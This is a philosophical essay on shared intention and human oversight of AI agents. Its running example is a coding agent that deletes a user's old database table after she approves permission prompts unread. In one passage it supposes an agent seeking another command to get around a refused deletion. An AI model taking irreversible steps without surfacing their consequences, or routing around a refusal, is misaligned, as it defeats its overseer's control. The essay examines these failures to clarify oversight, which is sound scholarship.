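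Releasing a partner is a better test than apologising, since it means giving something up. Queenie has reason to ask Rom's permission because he has a claim on her company and might prefer to keep it. Suppose Maya asks an agent, "Do you mind if we leave this until next week?" If the agent would agree to any such request, it isn't waiving a claim, and she loses nothing by not asking. One could build an agent that sometimes refused, but refusal alone wouldn't show that it had a claim, since a ticket barrier also blocks people without having a claim on them.

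If an agent can neither owe Maya anything nor release her, the two of them have no joint commitment, so on Gilbert's theory they don't share an intention, however well their plans fit together. The amended session did well against Bratman's conditions because the agent and Maya exchanged information and adjusted to each other, but that wouldn't make up for the missing commitment. Bratman's theory lets a session come closer to shared intention by degrees, whereas Gilbert's rules out shared intention unless the agent can be a party to a commitment.

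### The right to stop

Maya can stop the agent whenever she likes, without giving a reason. This can fit the concurrence rule because Gilbert allows people to agree on exceptions. In one version of the shopping trip, Queenie gets Rom to accept before they set out that she may turn back at any time. Because he has concurred in advance, she can "just decide" to turn back. In a looser case from the 2021 lecture, Patty runs into Fred on Fifth Avenue and they walk along "as long as that suits them both", so Fred has no grounds for complaint when Patty stops.

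So a stop button is compatible with a joint commitment, even if only one party has it. But Queenie's exception depends on Rom's consent, which gave up a claim he would otherwise have had. Maya had her right to withdraw before the session began, because the database belongs to her employer and she is responsible for the work. It would be more accurate to say that there was never a rule against her withdrawing than that the agent waived one. Gilbert limits the 2009 account to parties who have no authority over each other, and so does not say how it would apply to someone in Maya's position.

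The end of Patty and Fred's conversation is more relevant to oversight. Patty asks how far Fred is going, hears that he is walking to Central Park, and says she'll go there too. Fred replies with a slightly uneasy "O-kay". Patty could stop whenever she wanted, but she needed his agreement to stay with him all the way. An agent might similarly finish the customer table and start on the supplier table because it looks like the obvious next job. Nobody told it not to, but on Gilbert's account a human partner who did this would be at fault, because he had changed what they were doing without asking.

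A strict concurrence rule would be dangerous if it bound Maya as well as the agent. An agent with a real claim on her participation would have grounds to object when she tried to stop it, and might treat her attempt as a breach of their agreement. On Gilbert's view, Maya could be justified in breaking an obligation she still had. That would protect her from blame, but it wouldn't make the agent stop. Anyone modeling oversight on joint commitment would therefore have to include the overseer's freedom to withdraw in the terms from the start.

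### Machines as parties to commitments

Philosophers and roboticists were discussing whether machines can make commitments before today's AI agents existed. *Joint Commitments and Group Identification in Human-Robot Interaction* (Salice and Michael, 2017) examines whether engineers could design robots that take part in commitments with people. *The Sense of Commitment in Human–Robot Interaction* (Michael and Salice, 2016) sets out what it calls the "But robots can't commit!" objection. To be committed is to stick to something when a more attractive option comes along. A robot always takes the option its program ranks highest, so it seems unable to resist temptation. Even if engineers program it to rank keeping its commitments highest, one can still doubt that it acts *because* it is committed. Today's agents are trained and have no explicit ranking of options, but the same doubt arises about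 what training has instilled in them.

Michael and Salice don't try to answer the objection, and they stay neutral on whether a robot can have a commitment in the strict sense. They define such a commitment as an obligation that one party takes on by giving another an assurance, and that the other acknowledges. If Susie tells Jennifer that she'll pick up the children from school, and Jennifer acknowledges this, Susie is obligated to Jennifer to do it.

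In an abstract in ISOS's *The 12th biennal collective intentionality conference* (2020), one speaker tied commitment to being fit to be held responsible. On this view, robots arguably cannot properly have commitments or obligations or, strictly speaking, take part in joint action. People may still treat them as partners when it is useful, just as they might say that a chess program "wants" to protect its queen.

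Part of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what commitments are for. *Commitments in Human-Robot Interaction* (Fernandez Castro, Clodic and colleagues, 2019) compares a functional approach, on which commitments mainly reduce uncertainty, with a normative approach like Gilbert's, on which they create obligations that a partner can insist on. An agent that reliably keeps the old table until Friday reduces Maya's uncertainty, so she can plan around it even if it owes her nothing. But she has to know how reliable it is, and she can't assume as much about a machine as she could about another person. *Key Elements for Human-Robot Joint Action* (Clodic, Pacherie and colleagues, 2017) warns that people have trouble forming correct intuitions about what a robot can and can't do.

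### Feeling committed

Michael and Salice think designers can make progress without settling any of this, by working on people's *sense* of commitment. Their example is Polly and Pam, two factory workers who always smoke and talk together on the balcony during their afternoon break, though they have never agreed to. If Polly doesn't turn up one day, she may still feel that she owes Pam an explanation, especially if the habit has lasted three years rather than three weeks, or if Pam has to climb five flights of stairs to get there.

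People can also have this feeling about partners that nobody believes can make a commitment. For example, Sam picks up a ball while tidying the living room, his dog runs over, and Sam feels he ought to play fetch. Frank is relying on his phone for the address of a party, and when the battery dies he is as angry as if it had betrayed him, though he would deny that it had promised him anything.

Michael and Salice distinguish four forms this sense of commitment could take between a person and a robot, since each could feel committed to the other or sense that the other is committed. By their modest definition, a robot has a sense of being committed if it is motivated to do something partly because it registers that a person expects it to. An agent that recorded Maya's wish for a fallback and changed its plan for that reason would meet this definition, and no one would have to decide whether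 it was under an obligation.

The two human forms may have opposite effects on oversight. Michael suggests in *The Sense of Commitment in Joint Action*, a summary of a talk, that people who feel committed to a robot may stay vigilant even when it works so smoothly that the task becomes boring. That vigilance would be valuable in someone answering her fortieth permission prompt, though Michael offers the idea as a reason for doing the research, not as a finding. But if Maya senses that the agent is committed to *her*, she has a reason to relax. She expects it to look after her interests, as Frank expected his phone to have the address, and the expectation can be strong even if she would say that software can't owe her anything. A design that makes an agent seem loyal could easily produce both feelings at once.

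### A "we" with no partner

Searle's theory helps explain how an overseer could wrongly believe that an agent shares its intention. On that theory, the man who mistook a stretching runner for a stranded driver had a real we-intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that he could have had it even if he had been hallucinating and nobody else was there.

Bratman notes that he and Gilbert, despite their other disagreements, both reject this part of Searle's view as an account of *sharing*. They hold that people who act together must stand in some practical relation to each other, which a we-intention in each person's head does not establish. For Bratman, that relation consists of interlocking intentions and plans, and for Gilbert, it consists of obligations.

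Searle's view nevertheless describes Maya's side of the session well. She can organise her afternoon around the thought that "we" are moving the table, and that thought would be the same whether the agent were a partner, a tool that serves her goal, or a script that ignores her. She therefore can't tell which it is by examining her own intention. She would have to find out what the agent does when their plans conflict, and on Tuesday she approved the step that would have shown her.

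## Acting together under one party's direction

Oversight needs someone who can give orders, but most theories of shared intention have no place for orders. Shapiro objects to this because large undertakings seldom succeed unless somebody is in charge, and philosophers of action have mostly studied small-group activities such as duets. He also objects to the theories' assumption that everyone taking part is committed to the activity's success, since companies full of bored employees still get things done.

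Both of Shapiro's complaints are relevant to Maya's session. She can overrule her agent, and it is doubtful that the agent cares about the customer table in any sense. If the complaints are justified, neither fact prevents the two of them from moving the table together.

### A captain and her crew

In an example from Shapiro, some friends go sailing together and it goes badly. They can't coordinate in storms, and they waste time deciding whether to stop in Maine on the way to Nova Scotia because none of them minds either way. For their second voyage, they make one of the group captain. Shapiro sees no reason why having a captain should mean they are no longer sailing together, since they chose one in order to do it better.

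Shapiro argues that a captain is as committed as anyone to meshing subplans, which Bratman requires, even though the crew have to fit their plans to hers. If she plans to rig a sail herself, she must find out whether someone else is about to do it, and she risks disaster if she plans to dock in Maine while the crew plan to dock in Nova Scotia. Like the crew, she can negotiate or change her own mind, but she can also give an order. The crew must then revise their plans and can no longer bargain.

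Under Shapiro's definition, one person has authority over another within an activity when she intends him to adopt the content of her orders as subplans and revise any conflicting subplans, he intends to do so, and both intentions are common knowledge. This kind of authority doesn't make the orders right, and the leader of a gang of bank robbers can have it too. But a crew member who ignores his captain's order acts irrationally, even if the captain is a fool, because he is going against his own intention to follow her orders.

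So Maya could make two plans fit together by giving an order, and her power to do so wouldn't disqualify her as a partner. But she would still have work to do, just as Shapiro's captain keeps track of what her crew intend and how well they are doing so that she can change her own plans or theirs. The crew can take their cues from her, so they may pay less attention to one another. A captain who approved every course without looking at the chart would keep her authority but would no longer be making anyone's plans fit together.

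Maya's authority came with her job, whereas the friends gave the captain hers. Shapiro recognises that his definition is too personal for organisations, where a boss still has authority over an employee who doesn't intend to obey. Authority in an organisation usually belongs to an office. Whoever holds the office has that authority because most participants accept the plans that define the office, regardless of what any one of them intends.

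### Painters who don't care about the house

Shapiro illustrates his second complaint with an example in which Abel separately offers Baker and Charlie $1,000 each to do whatever he tells them. Baker scrapes the old paint off the house, and Charlie follows with a fresh coat. Halfway through, Charlie says he is quitting. Baker replies that it makes no difference to him, because he will get his money anyway. If Baker had intended that the two of them paint the house, he would have picked up the brush himself, told Abel or tried to persuade Charlie to stay. He intended only to do as Abel said. Yet if Charlie changes his mind and finishes the job, Shapiro holds that he and Baker have intentionally painted the house together.

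The terms of payment matter here. If Abel paid only for a finished house, both men would have a reason to intend that they finish it, and Bratman's theory could cover them. As things stand, neither Bratman's conditions nor Gilbert's joint commitment describes them, and Shapiro offers a replacement with five conditions:

1. There is a shared plan for the group to do the thing.
2. Each member intentionally follows their own part of the plan.
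3. They resolve conflicts about it peacefully and openly.
4. All of this is common knowledge.
5. The thing happens because of the plan and because they follow it.

People share a plan when somebody designed it, at least in part, for them to carry out together, and they accept it. A person accepts a plan only if she is committed to doing her own part and to letting the others do theirs. She needn't know what those parts are, as long as she could find out. In a large group, it is enough that most members accept the plan.

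It follows that people can act together even when nobody intends the result. A parent asks two children to pick up their toys, making clear that it is only a request and merely hoping they will. Each child picks up toys to please the parent and hopes the other won't. Shapiro thinks they have cleaned the room together.

He treats Bratman's theory as a special case of his own. If the shared plan is only "we paint the house", the participants have to work out the rest, and people who don't intend the joint result have no reason to do so. If someone else supplies the details, the participants can be indifferent to the result. But indifferent participants will probably need detailed guidance, and perhaps also someone to monitor them and settle conflicts. Maya's request to her agent was about as short as a plan can be, which suits a partner who is committed to the outcome.

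### Dancing to someone else's plan

Salomone-Sehr (2023), in *How to be minimalist about shared agency*, removes even the requirement that participants accept the plan. On this account, parties act together if and only if their activities conform to a common plan and the plan helps explain why they jointly conform to it. A plan describes how a set of actions should fit together for some purpose. Salomone-Sehr models it as P = ⟨A, G, h⟩, where A is the set of actions, G is the set of purposes, and h is a function that represents how the actions depend on one another. For Maya's table, A would include copying the rows, comparing the counts and switching the application over, G would be a working table in the new database, and h would specify that the switch must wait for the comparison.

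The plan must explain the conformity, which rules out coincidences such as two people picking up plastic bottles on the same beach on the same day.

Salomone-Sehr's main example is a ballet company with a self-absorbed dancer who wishes she had the audience's attention to herself. If the others failed to turn up, she would gladly perform alone and wouldn't call to ask what had happened. Suppose all the dancers are like her, and each intends only to perform her own steps. They then have no overlapping intentions to share. To rule out an intention held by the company as a whole, Salomone-Sehr adds an authoritarian choreographer who makes every decision, so the intention to stage the piece is the choreographer's alone. The dancers have no we-intention, unlike those in Searle's outdoor ballet, but they are still performing together because the choreography explains why their movements fit.

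The definition is very broad. On Salomone-Sehr's view, the British prisoners of war who built the bridge over the River Kwai acted together with the Japanese troops who forced them to build it. The definition also covers a vain dancer who gives her best because the choreographer has hidden the rest of the company from her, although Salomone-Sehr concedes that this case is marginal. Acting together in this sense is compatible with threats and deception, so it would give Maya no reason to expect her agent to look after her interests.

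These examples also don't settle whether Maya acts together with the agent. Baker paints with Charlie, and the dancers dance with each other, but Abel and the choreographer only make the plans. Neither story shows that they act together with the people who carry those plans out. The captain is different because she also sails the boat. If Maya typed a request and went home, she would be like Abel with a single painter, and there might be no joint action. If she had divided the job among three agents, they might act together without her. To be a participant, she needs a part of her own in the plan. The amended plan gives her one, because she has to check the new table before the agent deletes the old copy. In the original session, her only part is to answer prompts, which she does without reading them.

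### Taking over an intention

The planner's side of this arrangement is fairly clear, but it is less clear what happens in the mind of the person who follows the plan. In Roth's example of a birthday dinner, I have agreed that you will decide where we eat, you choose an Indian restaurant, and we go. If I had considered your choice and then agreed to it, you would only have made a suggestion. For you to have *decided*, your intention must settle the matter for me, as my own decision would. Roth calls this acting directly on another person's intention.

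Roth points to two features that distinguish acting under another person's direction from taking orders from a dictator. If you choose a restaurant for us, I can still reject your decision if I learn that the restaurant is closed or that you ignored things that matter to me. The authority can also run in both directions, since once I have taken up your aim, I may choose the means and so settle that question for you.

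Roth argues that the follower can take over the reasons along with the intention. Suppose I decide to move a sofa so that a new fridge can get past. While I push, I think only about the sofa, but I am still moving it for the fridge, and if the fridge won't fit through, I haven't moved the sofa far enough. Roth says that I am *entitled* to this reason even though I'm not attending to it, and that people can be entitled to one another's reasons in the same way.

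Roth's example is a driver in an unfamiliar city whose guide tells him to turn left. The driver doesn't know the route, but he turns left to get to High Street, because that is the guide's reason. One can tell because he will ask about the road if it seems to lead east when the guide said that downtown was south. Someone who was turning only to comply with the instruction would have less reason to ask, since a left turn is simple enough. Roth thinks that people rarely obey so narrowly and that it would take something like elite military training to make them do so.

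The entitlement fails if the follower can't understand the reasons or would never endorse them, and also has no way of talking to the person who gave the instruction. Consent doesn't make up for this, since a patient can consent to an operation without exercising any agency in it. Roth describes someone who lets another person decide, but has no access to the reasons, as just "doing your bidding", which he doesn't count as sharing agency.

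Story (2020), in *Essays Concerning the Social Dimensions of Human Agency*, extends Roth's idea to directives in general. He holds that a directive normally communicates the director's intention for the recipient, who adopts it without deliberating afresh. Many philosophers hold instead that an order gives its recipient a reason to act, which he can weigh against others. Story imagines a colleague phoning to ask him to find a document in their shared office. She sends him to the filing cabinet, then the bookshelf, then her desk, where he finds it. She decides where to look, so he only has to search. If he had to weigh each instruction before acting on it, they would lose much of the benefit of dividing the work this way.

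On this view, the director's purpose also sets a standard for what the other person does. A soldier who guards a door only for his pay still fails if this does nothing for the larger operation. But the person being directed needn't obey blindly. An employee lets his employer decide what he does at work but not in his private life, and he will abandon a delivery to help someone in urgent need. Story thinks this readiness to revise a plan is part of what makes the action the employee's own as well as the employer's.

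Story doubts, however, that giving a directive is enough to make an action joint. In one example, a chief executive tells a public relations officer to announce that profits are rising when they are falling, and then never thinks about it again. The announcement belongs to both of them in a morally important sense, but it would be odd to say that they made it jointly, especially if the executive died before it went out. The example supports the earlier suspicion that Maya has to do more than make a request.

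### What Maya's instruction contained

In her first message, Maya communicated one intention, that the agent move the customer table. She left the means open, and the agent chose four steps. Story allows for this, since someone who takes over a very general intention may have to decide how to carry it out. The agent could say in its defence that when people move something, they don't usually leave it where it was. But even if Maya's request implied that the old copy would eventually be deleted, it did not include deleting it at once, a step the agent added through its own reasoning about means.

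According to Shapiro, when a shared plan leaves something open, participants may have to devise their own subplans, but these don't become part of the shared plan until the others accept them. For example, a painter may be committed to letting his partner paint without being committed to letting him have the ladder for the next hour. Deleting immediately was the agent's own subplan, so it became part of the shared plan only if Maya accepted it.

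Shapiro allows people to accept parts of a plan that they haven't looked at, so the answer is less favourable to Maya than one might expect. If she had resolved to let the agent do its part by any method, she would have accepted the deletion too. But she only answered each request as it came up. An overseer who gives blanket permission at the start has a weaker excuse than Maya does.

Maya can find firmer support in Salomone-Sehr, who argues that a plan can cause people to do what it describes without their carrying it out. A mother plans for her son and daughter to do their share of the chores by cleaning their rooms, and mentions this to their father. He is only half listening, but the mention of cleaning rooms gives him the idea of ordering the boy to clean his as punishment for something else. The girl copies her brother. The mother's plan caused both children to clean their rooms, but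 they were not carrying it out, because it didn't bring this about in the way she had planned. Maya's request likewise led to the deletion, but she had never planned for the move to happen that way. On this account, the most she and the agent did together under *her* plan was to move the table.

Roth's example of the driver illustrates what the agent lacked. The agent didn't know about Friday, just as the driver doesn't know the route, but it could have noticed that its next step would leave Maya with nothing to go back to if the new table was wrong. A follower thinking about the purpose of the move would have asked Maya whether she wanted that.

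### When the agent proposes and the overseer complies

Now suppose the prompts have been coming all afternoon and Maya is tired. Officially, the agent proposes each step and she decides. By Roth's standard, a proposal settles nothing until the other party has considered it and agreed. But Maya now approves each prompt without considering it, as if its content were already settled. She is behaving like someone complying with a directive, and the agent has in practice become the director, although nobody gave it that role and she could take back control at any moment.

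Under Salomone-Sehr's definition, people can act together without realising it. Some subway stations have footprint stickers on the floor to keep passengers from colliding, and most passengers who follow them carry out the planner's scheme together without thinking about it. If the agent's list of steps is a common plan, and Maya's approvals are her part in it, then she may be in the same position as these passengers. She and the agent would have deleted the table together under the agent's plan, though not under hers.

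One could resist this conclusion by arguing that the plan wasn't carried out as intended. If the plan is for an overseer to read each prompt and then decide, an unread approval departs from it, much as the father's punishment departed from the mother's plan. But if the agent's plan requires only that someone press the key, Maya did what the plan required. Whether her approvals meet the definition therefore depends on which plan they belong to. Neither result shows that she intended the deletion, since people can act together on this account without intending what they jointly do.

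Roth's and Story's accounts are better at separating delegation from fatigue. Another overseer might judge that the agent knows more than she does about file formats, tell it to settle those questions as it thinks best, and approve the relevant steps without weighing them again. Like the friend who lets someone else choose the restaurant, she has handed over a limited matter, could follow the agent's reasons if it explained them, and would take the decision back if something looked wrong.

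Maya stopped reading without handing over any particular decision, so the agent decided whatever came up afterwards, including the deletion. She had no access to its reasons because she never looked at what it was proposing. By Roth's standard, she would have been entitled to reject its decision, since it didn't take into account something she thought important. Story expects people who act on someone else's intention to keep watching for changes that would make the plan a bad one, and Maya had stopped doing that.

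Maya's keypress still authorised the deletion. Shapiro explains how this can happen with the example of a bank manager stamping a loan application "Approved". Organisations adopt rules that make such acts count whatever the person was thinking, because finding out would burden everyone else. A permission prompt relies on a similar rule. The agent doesn't have to judge whether Maya is paying attention, so she can exercise her authority without making a decision.

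### Is every obedient machine a partner?

If a central plan were enough for joint action, a washing machine and a ten-line script that copies a table every night would both seem to qualify as partners. Each does what its owner's plan requires, and the plan helps to explain why. There would then be little point in asking whether Maya's agent is a partner.

The best reply comes from Salomone-Sehr's use of the word "activities" to mean behaviour that is intentional under some description. If I tie you up, put you in the trunk of my car and drive to New York, we do not go there together, because you exercised no agency. The self-absorbed dancers do perform together, because each intends her own steps. A production plan can assign jobs to machines as well as workers, but this doesn't make the machines participants. Salomone-Sehr excludes even honeybees, because non-human animals do not seem capable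 of the relevant kind of intentional behaviour.

On this reply, obedience isn't what disqualifies the washing machine, since Baker and Charlie are obedient too. An agent's training to comply wouldn't by itself exclude it either. On Salomone-Sehr's account, the prisoners at the River Kwai acted together with their captors even though they hadn't chosen their situation, so an agent isn't excluded just because it never chose to be obedient. Story does deny, however, that a brainwashed soldier follows orders autonomously. Whether the agent qualifies depends on whether it does anything intentionally when it copies the rows.

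Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, classifies agents by what they can do. He counts even a simple robot as an agent, using the philosopher Philip Pettit's example of one that looks for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket. A more advanced agent pursues its goals within rules, under an authority that can stop it or take over. Nyholm argues that machines such as self-driving cars are junior partners in a collaboration with the people who start, supervise and manage them, rather than acting independently. Maya's coding agent fits this description well.

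But an automated insulin pump does this too. It pursues a target blood sugar level, adjusts the dose using sensor readings, stays within fixed limits and lets its wearer override it. She relies on it heavily, but it would be a stretch to say that she and the pump manage her diabetes together in the way the friends sail to Nova Scotia together. People can supervise things they are merely using. If supervised pursuit of a goal were enough for partnership, the reply to the washing machine example would exclude very little.

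The other theories suggest stricter tests. Shapiro's participants are committed to letting the others do their parts. An agent that looked for another command with the same effect after a deletion was refused would not have accepted a plan in which Maya decides. Roth's driver speaks up when an instruction seems to defeat its own purpose. A capable agent, unlike a script, may do this in situations that nobody anticipated. Nyholm himself reserves a higher grade of agency for those who can understand criticism of their actions and either defend them or change course.

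An overseer can check for all of this by watching an agent's behaviour, although good behaviour would not prove the agent has intentions. On Tuesday, Maya's agent left Maya's part to her, as Shapiro requires of participants, but it didn't speak up, which Roth's driver would have done.

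## Oversight as control and answerability, without shared intention

An agent that spoke up, as Roth's driver does, might have saved Maya's table. A simple rule that blocked every deletion until Friday would have saved it without sharing any intention with her. Cases like this support the view that shared intention is the wrong test for oversight. On this view, Maya's employer needs to know that the agent will do what the people responsible for it have reason to want, and that one of those people will answer for what happens. Neither depends on whether Maya and the agent share an intention.

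Sharing an intention wouldn't guarantee good oversight. The pillager and the plunderer shared one, and so did the friends who couldn't coordinate in storms on their first voyage. Control is also easier to test than shared intention. An engineer can change an instruction and see whether the agent's behaviour changes, but nobody has an equally direct test of whether an agent has an intention to share. A shared intention also involves only the parties who have it, while the harm often falls on someone else. If a customer loses records because of the deletion, he is owed an explanation, however well Maya and her agent were working together.

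### Being in the loop is not enough

The idea of "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Many scholars and policymakers agreed that people should keep such control, but had no detailed account of what it was. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to give one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that having a person in the loop isn't enough, since her whole task might be to push a button by reflex when a light goes on. Maya's afternoon of approvals looks a lot like that task. Even someone whose actions make a real difference may lack control if she can't respond properly in the circumstances or doesn't understand what the system can do.

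Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their own account on the work of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action when it comes from a way of deciding that is their own and responds to reasons. Someone with agoraphobia may see that a person in the street needs help and still be unable to go out, so his way of deciding doesn't respond to a reason he recognises. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process by which people decide and act, and arrive at two conditions, tracking and tracing.

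*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons. A system tracks a reason only if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different. This test comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose you turn off a Wimbledon final between Federer and Nadal as Federer serves for the match, sure that he has won. In fact rain has stopped play, and the broadcaster is showing last year's final. Federer does go on to win, so your belief is true, but you didn't know it, because you would have believed the same if he had lost. A system can likewise produce good results without tracking the relevant reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was relying on the snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

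Maya's agent passes this test only in part. It tracked her answer, because it would have stopped if she had refused the deletion. But it would have proposed the deletion on Tuesday whether she wanted to keep the old copy until Friday, for a year or not at all, so it didn't track her wish for a fallback.

The relevant reasons can belong to people other than the overseer. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) emphasises that humans can control a system indirectly, through its designers or through legislators. An agent that refused to delete a table because the law required the company to keep it would be tracking the legislators' reasons, even if Maya wanted the table gone. Control also does not make a system good. In one of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's cases, a commander who wants to carry out an unlawful attack knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. She is clearly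 to blame because the weapon is under her control.

*Tracing* requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may legitimately hold her responsible for its effects. Theories of responsibility use the same idea to explain why a drunk driver is responsible for a crash he could no longer prevent. His responsibility traces back to his decision to drink.

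Nobody meets the condition when one person understands only the system's limits and another understands only their responsibility for its use. Programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that the commander will answer for its use, while the commander accepts that responsibility but overrates the weapon. Something similar could happen between the engineers who know how a coding agent handles vague requests and an overseer who knows only that she is responsible for the database. It is less clear that Maya fails the condition, since the prompt was on her screen and she was in a position to understand the deletion. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also want the people responsible to be able and motivated to prevent harm in practice, and a formal duty to read prompts doesn't ensure that.

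### Near and distant reasons

An agent can track some of a person's reasons and miss others, so a theory of control has to specify which ones matter. Baum and colleagues sort reasons by their distance from an action. "Proximal" reasons are close to the action in time and narrow in scope, such as a reason to brake now or to send this draft. "Distal" reasons include longer-term plans, values, institutional rules and the commitments that come with a role. A self-driving car may slow, merge and give way perfectly but still fail to track its driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly.

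Plans in Bratman's sense, such as Maya's plan to keep a fallback until Friday, are among these distant reasons. A permission prompt records only a near reason, her answer about a single command.

The theory also has to explain why these reasons are *hers*. If an agent ought to respond to whatever would make the world better, we cannot tell from its good behaviour who controls it. Baum and colleagues answer that the reasons come with the overseer's roles. She has a duty of confidentiality as a member of her institution, and a duty to make time for students as their supervisor. An agent that tracks these reasons is tracking hers, even if the duties ultimately rest on moral principles that apply to everyone. The theory therefore applies only where an identifiable person occupies such a role.

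### The Secretary Agent

Baum and colleagues develop their theory through an example they call the Secretary Agent. The head of a research group has an AI agent that sorts her messages, drafts routine replies, arranges meetings and declines unimportant requests. The agent handles dozens of items an hour, so if she had to approve each one, she would lose most of the time it was supposed to save her.

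Approving them all would not give her proper control either. Over a week, the agent declines several meetings, each for a sensible reason, such as because the slot is taken or the topic is peripheral. Most of those it turns away are students who want supervision, because they tend to ask at short notice, when journalists and collaborators have already booked the time. She takes mentoring seriously and would object to the pattern, but no single refusal reveals it. The agent also forwards an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen people, each with some reason to see it, until the confidential work is circulating more widely than she would have allowed.

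Even an overseer who never tired and read every item with full attention could approve each refusal and still end up with a result she rejects. Reviewing the overall pattern afterwards would reveal the problem, but by then the students would already have gone without supervision.

Baum and colleagues therefore want *anticipatory oversight* to complement the review of actions. Before the agent starts work, the overseer sets out her distant reasons in what they call a normative agenda. The agenda states what the agent should pursue, what it may and may not do, which considerations to weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must consult her. They draw on Thomas Sheridan's account of supervising automated systems, in which a person plans, instructs the machine, monitors it, intervenes and learns from the result. Monitoring is the hardest of these to do well for long, so they shift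 more of the work to before and after the agent acts.

The agenda can't be complete, because a good reason in one case may not be a good reason in another. For example, the agent may be allowed to decline unsolicited media requests, but it should lose that permission if the journalist is an old collaborator. The overseer writes down what she can, lets the agent work, inspects the record and revises the agenda. After the first week, she might realize that she had always expected students to get priority but had never put it into words. Baum and colleagues call this process a spiral, because each round starts from a more developed agenda.

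The spiral suits an agent that makes the same kind of choice hundreds of times. It helps Maya much less, because she is moving the table only once, and discovering afterwards that she wanted a fallback won't bring it back. She needs a rule that the agent must consult her before doing anything irreversible, but on Tuesday the agent did consult her. Anticipatory oversight would have handed the decision back to a person looking at a prompt. It might still have helped by reducing the number of prompts, so that this one stood out. Baum and colleagues leave open how much people can inspect before they lose vigilance.

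### Four kinds of failure

Baum and colleagues distinguish failures by the stage at which they occur, which also helps establish who must answer for them. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example with the Secretary Agent | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The overseer leaves out something that her role required | She doesn't mention supervision meetings | The overseer |
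| Translation | The system can't put the agenda into a form that the agent can use | The software reduces "give students priority unless something is urgent" to a fixed list of names | The provider |
| Compliance | The agent doesn't act in line with the agenda | It forwards a manuscript that the agenda marks as confidential | The provider |
| Inspection | Nobody properly checks the record against the agenda | She skips the weekly review, or the software keeps no readable record | The overseer if she was careless, the provider if the record was unusable |

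Tuesday's deletion began with a failure of specification, because Maya never mentioned Friday. If she had mentioned it and the agent had agreed but deleted the table on Wednesday, that would have been a failure of compliance.

If the software summarises a long conversation and loses the condition, the failure is harder to classify. It could be a failure of translation or of compliance, and the provider would have to answer for either. But an overseer who ignored Anthropic's advice to keep lasting rules in a separate file would also have to explain why.

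### Answering without being at fault

Baum and colleagues use "answering for an outcome" to mean giving one's reasons to someone entitled to ask for them. Suppose a student asks the head of the group why the agent kept declining her requests. The head might *justify* the refusals by showing that they were right, given her other commitments. She might instead offer an *excuse*, admitting that the agenda was inadequate but arguing that she couldn't reasonably have known. She is open to blame only if she can do neither. The student is still entitled to an answer even if nobody can reconstruct which factors went into the agent's decisions.

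The hardest case is one in which nobody did anything wrong. The agenda was adequate and the head inspected the agent's work conscientiously, but a confidential draft leaked through an interaction that no earlier record had revealed. Many theories imply that nobody is responsible, because nobody was at fault or could have foreseen the leak. The philosopher David Shoemaker argues that a person must answer for something only if she had an opportunity, in the situation itself, to respond to the reasons against it.

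Baum and colleagues adopt a reply that one of them, Maximilian Kiener, developed in earlier work. The head may have had no opportunity to prevent this particular leak, but she had an earlier opportunity to guard against leaks in general, which she used by writing and revising the agenda. Since her role required her to guard against that type of harm, she still owes the affected collaborator an account, even if it turns out that she did everything she should have. They call this *strict moral answerability*, by analogy with offences for which the law requires neither intention nor negligence.

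If the provider's software contributed to the leak, the provider is also fully answerable, but the head is no less answerable as a result. Baum and colleagues reject the picture of responsibility as a pie, in which a bigger slice for one party leaves less for the others. Who should pay compensation is a separate question.

On this account the agent owes nothing to anyone, which avoids the difficulty in Gilbert's theory. But people in a real workplace may not distinguish between answering for a harm and taking the blame for it. Gaube and colleagues warn that overseers can become scapegoats for the failures of designers or organisations. An overseer who has to explain every harm could easily become one, particularly if her employer gives her no time to inspect anything.

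Kiener's reply also depends on the overseer having had a real chance to take precautions, and writing an agenda is a poor precaution if the agent can't reliably follow it. Baum and colleagues think the record of deployed agents suggests that current systems don't meet their requirements. They conclude that if high-risk agents can't be overseen effectively without meeting those requirements, organisations should put off deploying them until effective oversight is possible.

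### Luck and the appearance of control

One objection is that anticipatory oversight makes people responsible for their luck. Two overseers might write equally careful agendas, and only one of them might face a case that hers doesn't cover. Baum and colleagues accept that their theory only relocates luck, which now lies in whether an overseer's agenda happens to anticipate what comes up rather than in whether the agent happens to act well on a given occasion. They reply that this doesn't turn bad luck into fault. Both overseers are answerable whatever happens, but the one who faces the uncovered case has an excuse if she couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. In their view, anyone who takes on a role accepts some of the luck that goes with it.

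The reply works better in theory than in practice, because nobody is likely to ask the lucky overseer for an explanation. If a colleague of Maya's also forgets to mention a fallback, but his new table turns out to be complete, he will never have to account for the omission.

A second objection is that agendas and inspection records could create an illusion of control, since an organisation could fill in the documents and hold the reviews without changing what its agents do. Baum and colleagues concede that nothing in their theory prevents this, and argue only that it makes the pretence easier to spot. A real agenda contains reasons and exceptions rather than a flat checklist, and a real inspection involves looking for patterns across many actions. The overseer also remains answerable whether or not she completed the paperwork. All of this helps only if somebody outside the routine checks.

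### Yao's three types and the Davos sponsorship

Yao applies Bratman's theory differently, to tort law, which determines who must compensate whom for harm. Yao argues that current AI systems can't be partners in Bratman's full sense, because they have no we-intentions or normative commitments and can't take part in genuine common knowledge. But Bratman's conditions can still help a court identify what went wrong. The court can examine a log of the session to find where the agent left the task the user had authorised, even if it can't easily establish what the user meant by a vague instruction and can't read an intention out of a neural network.

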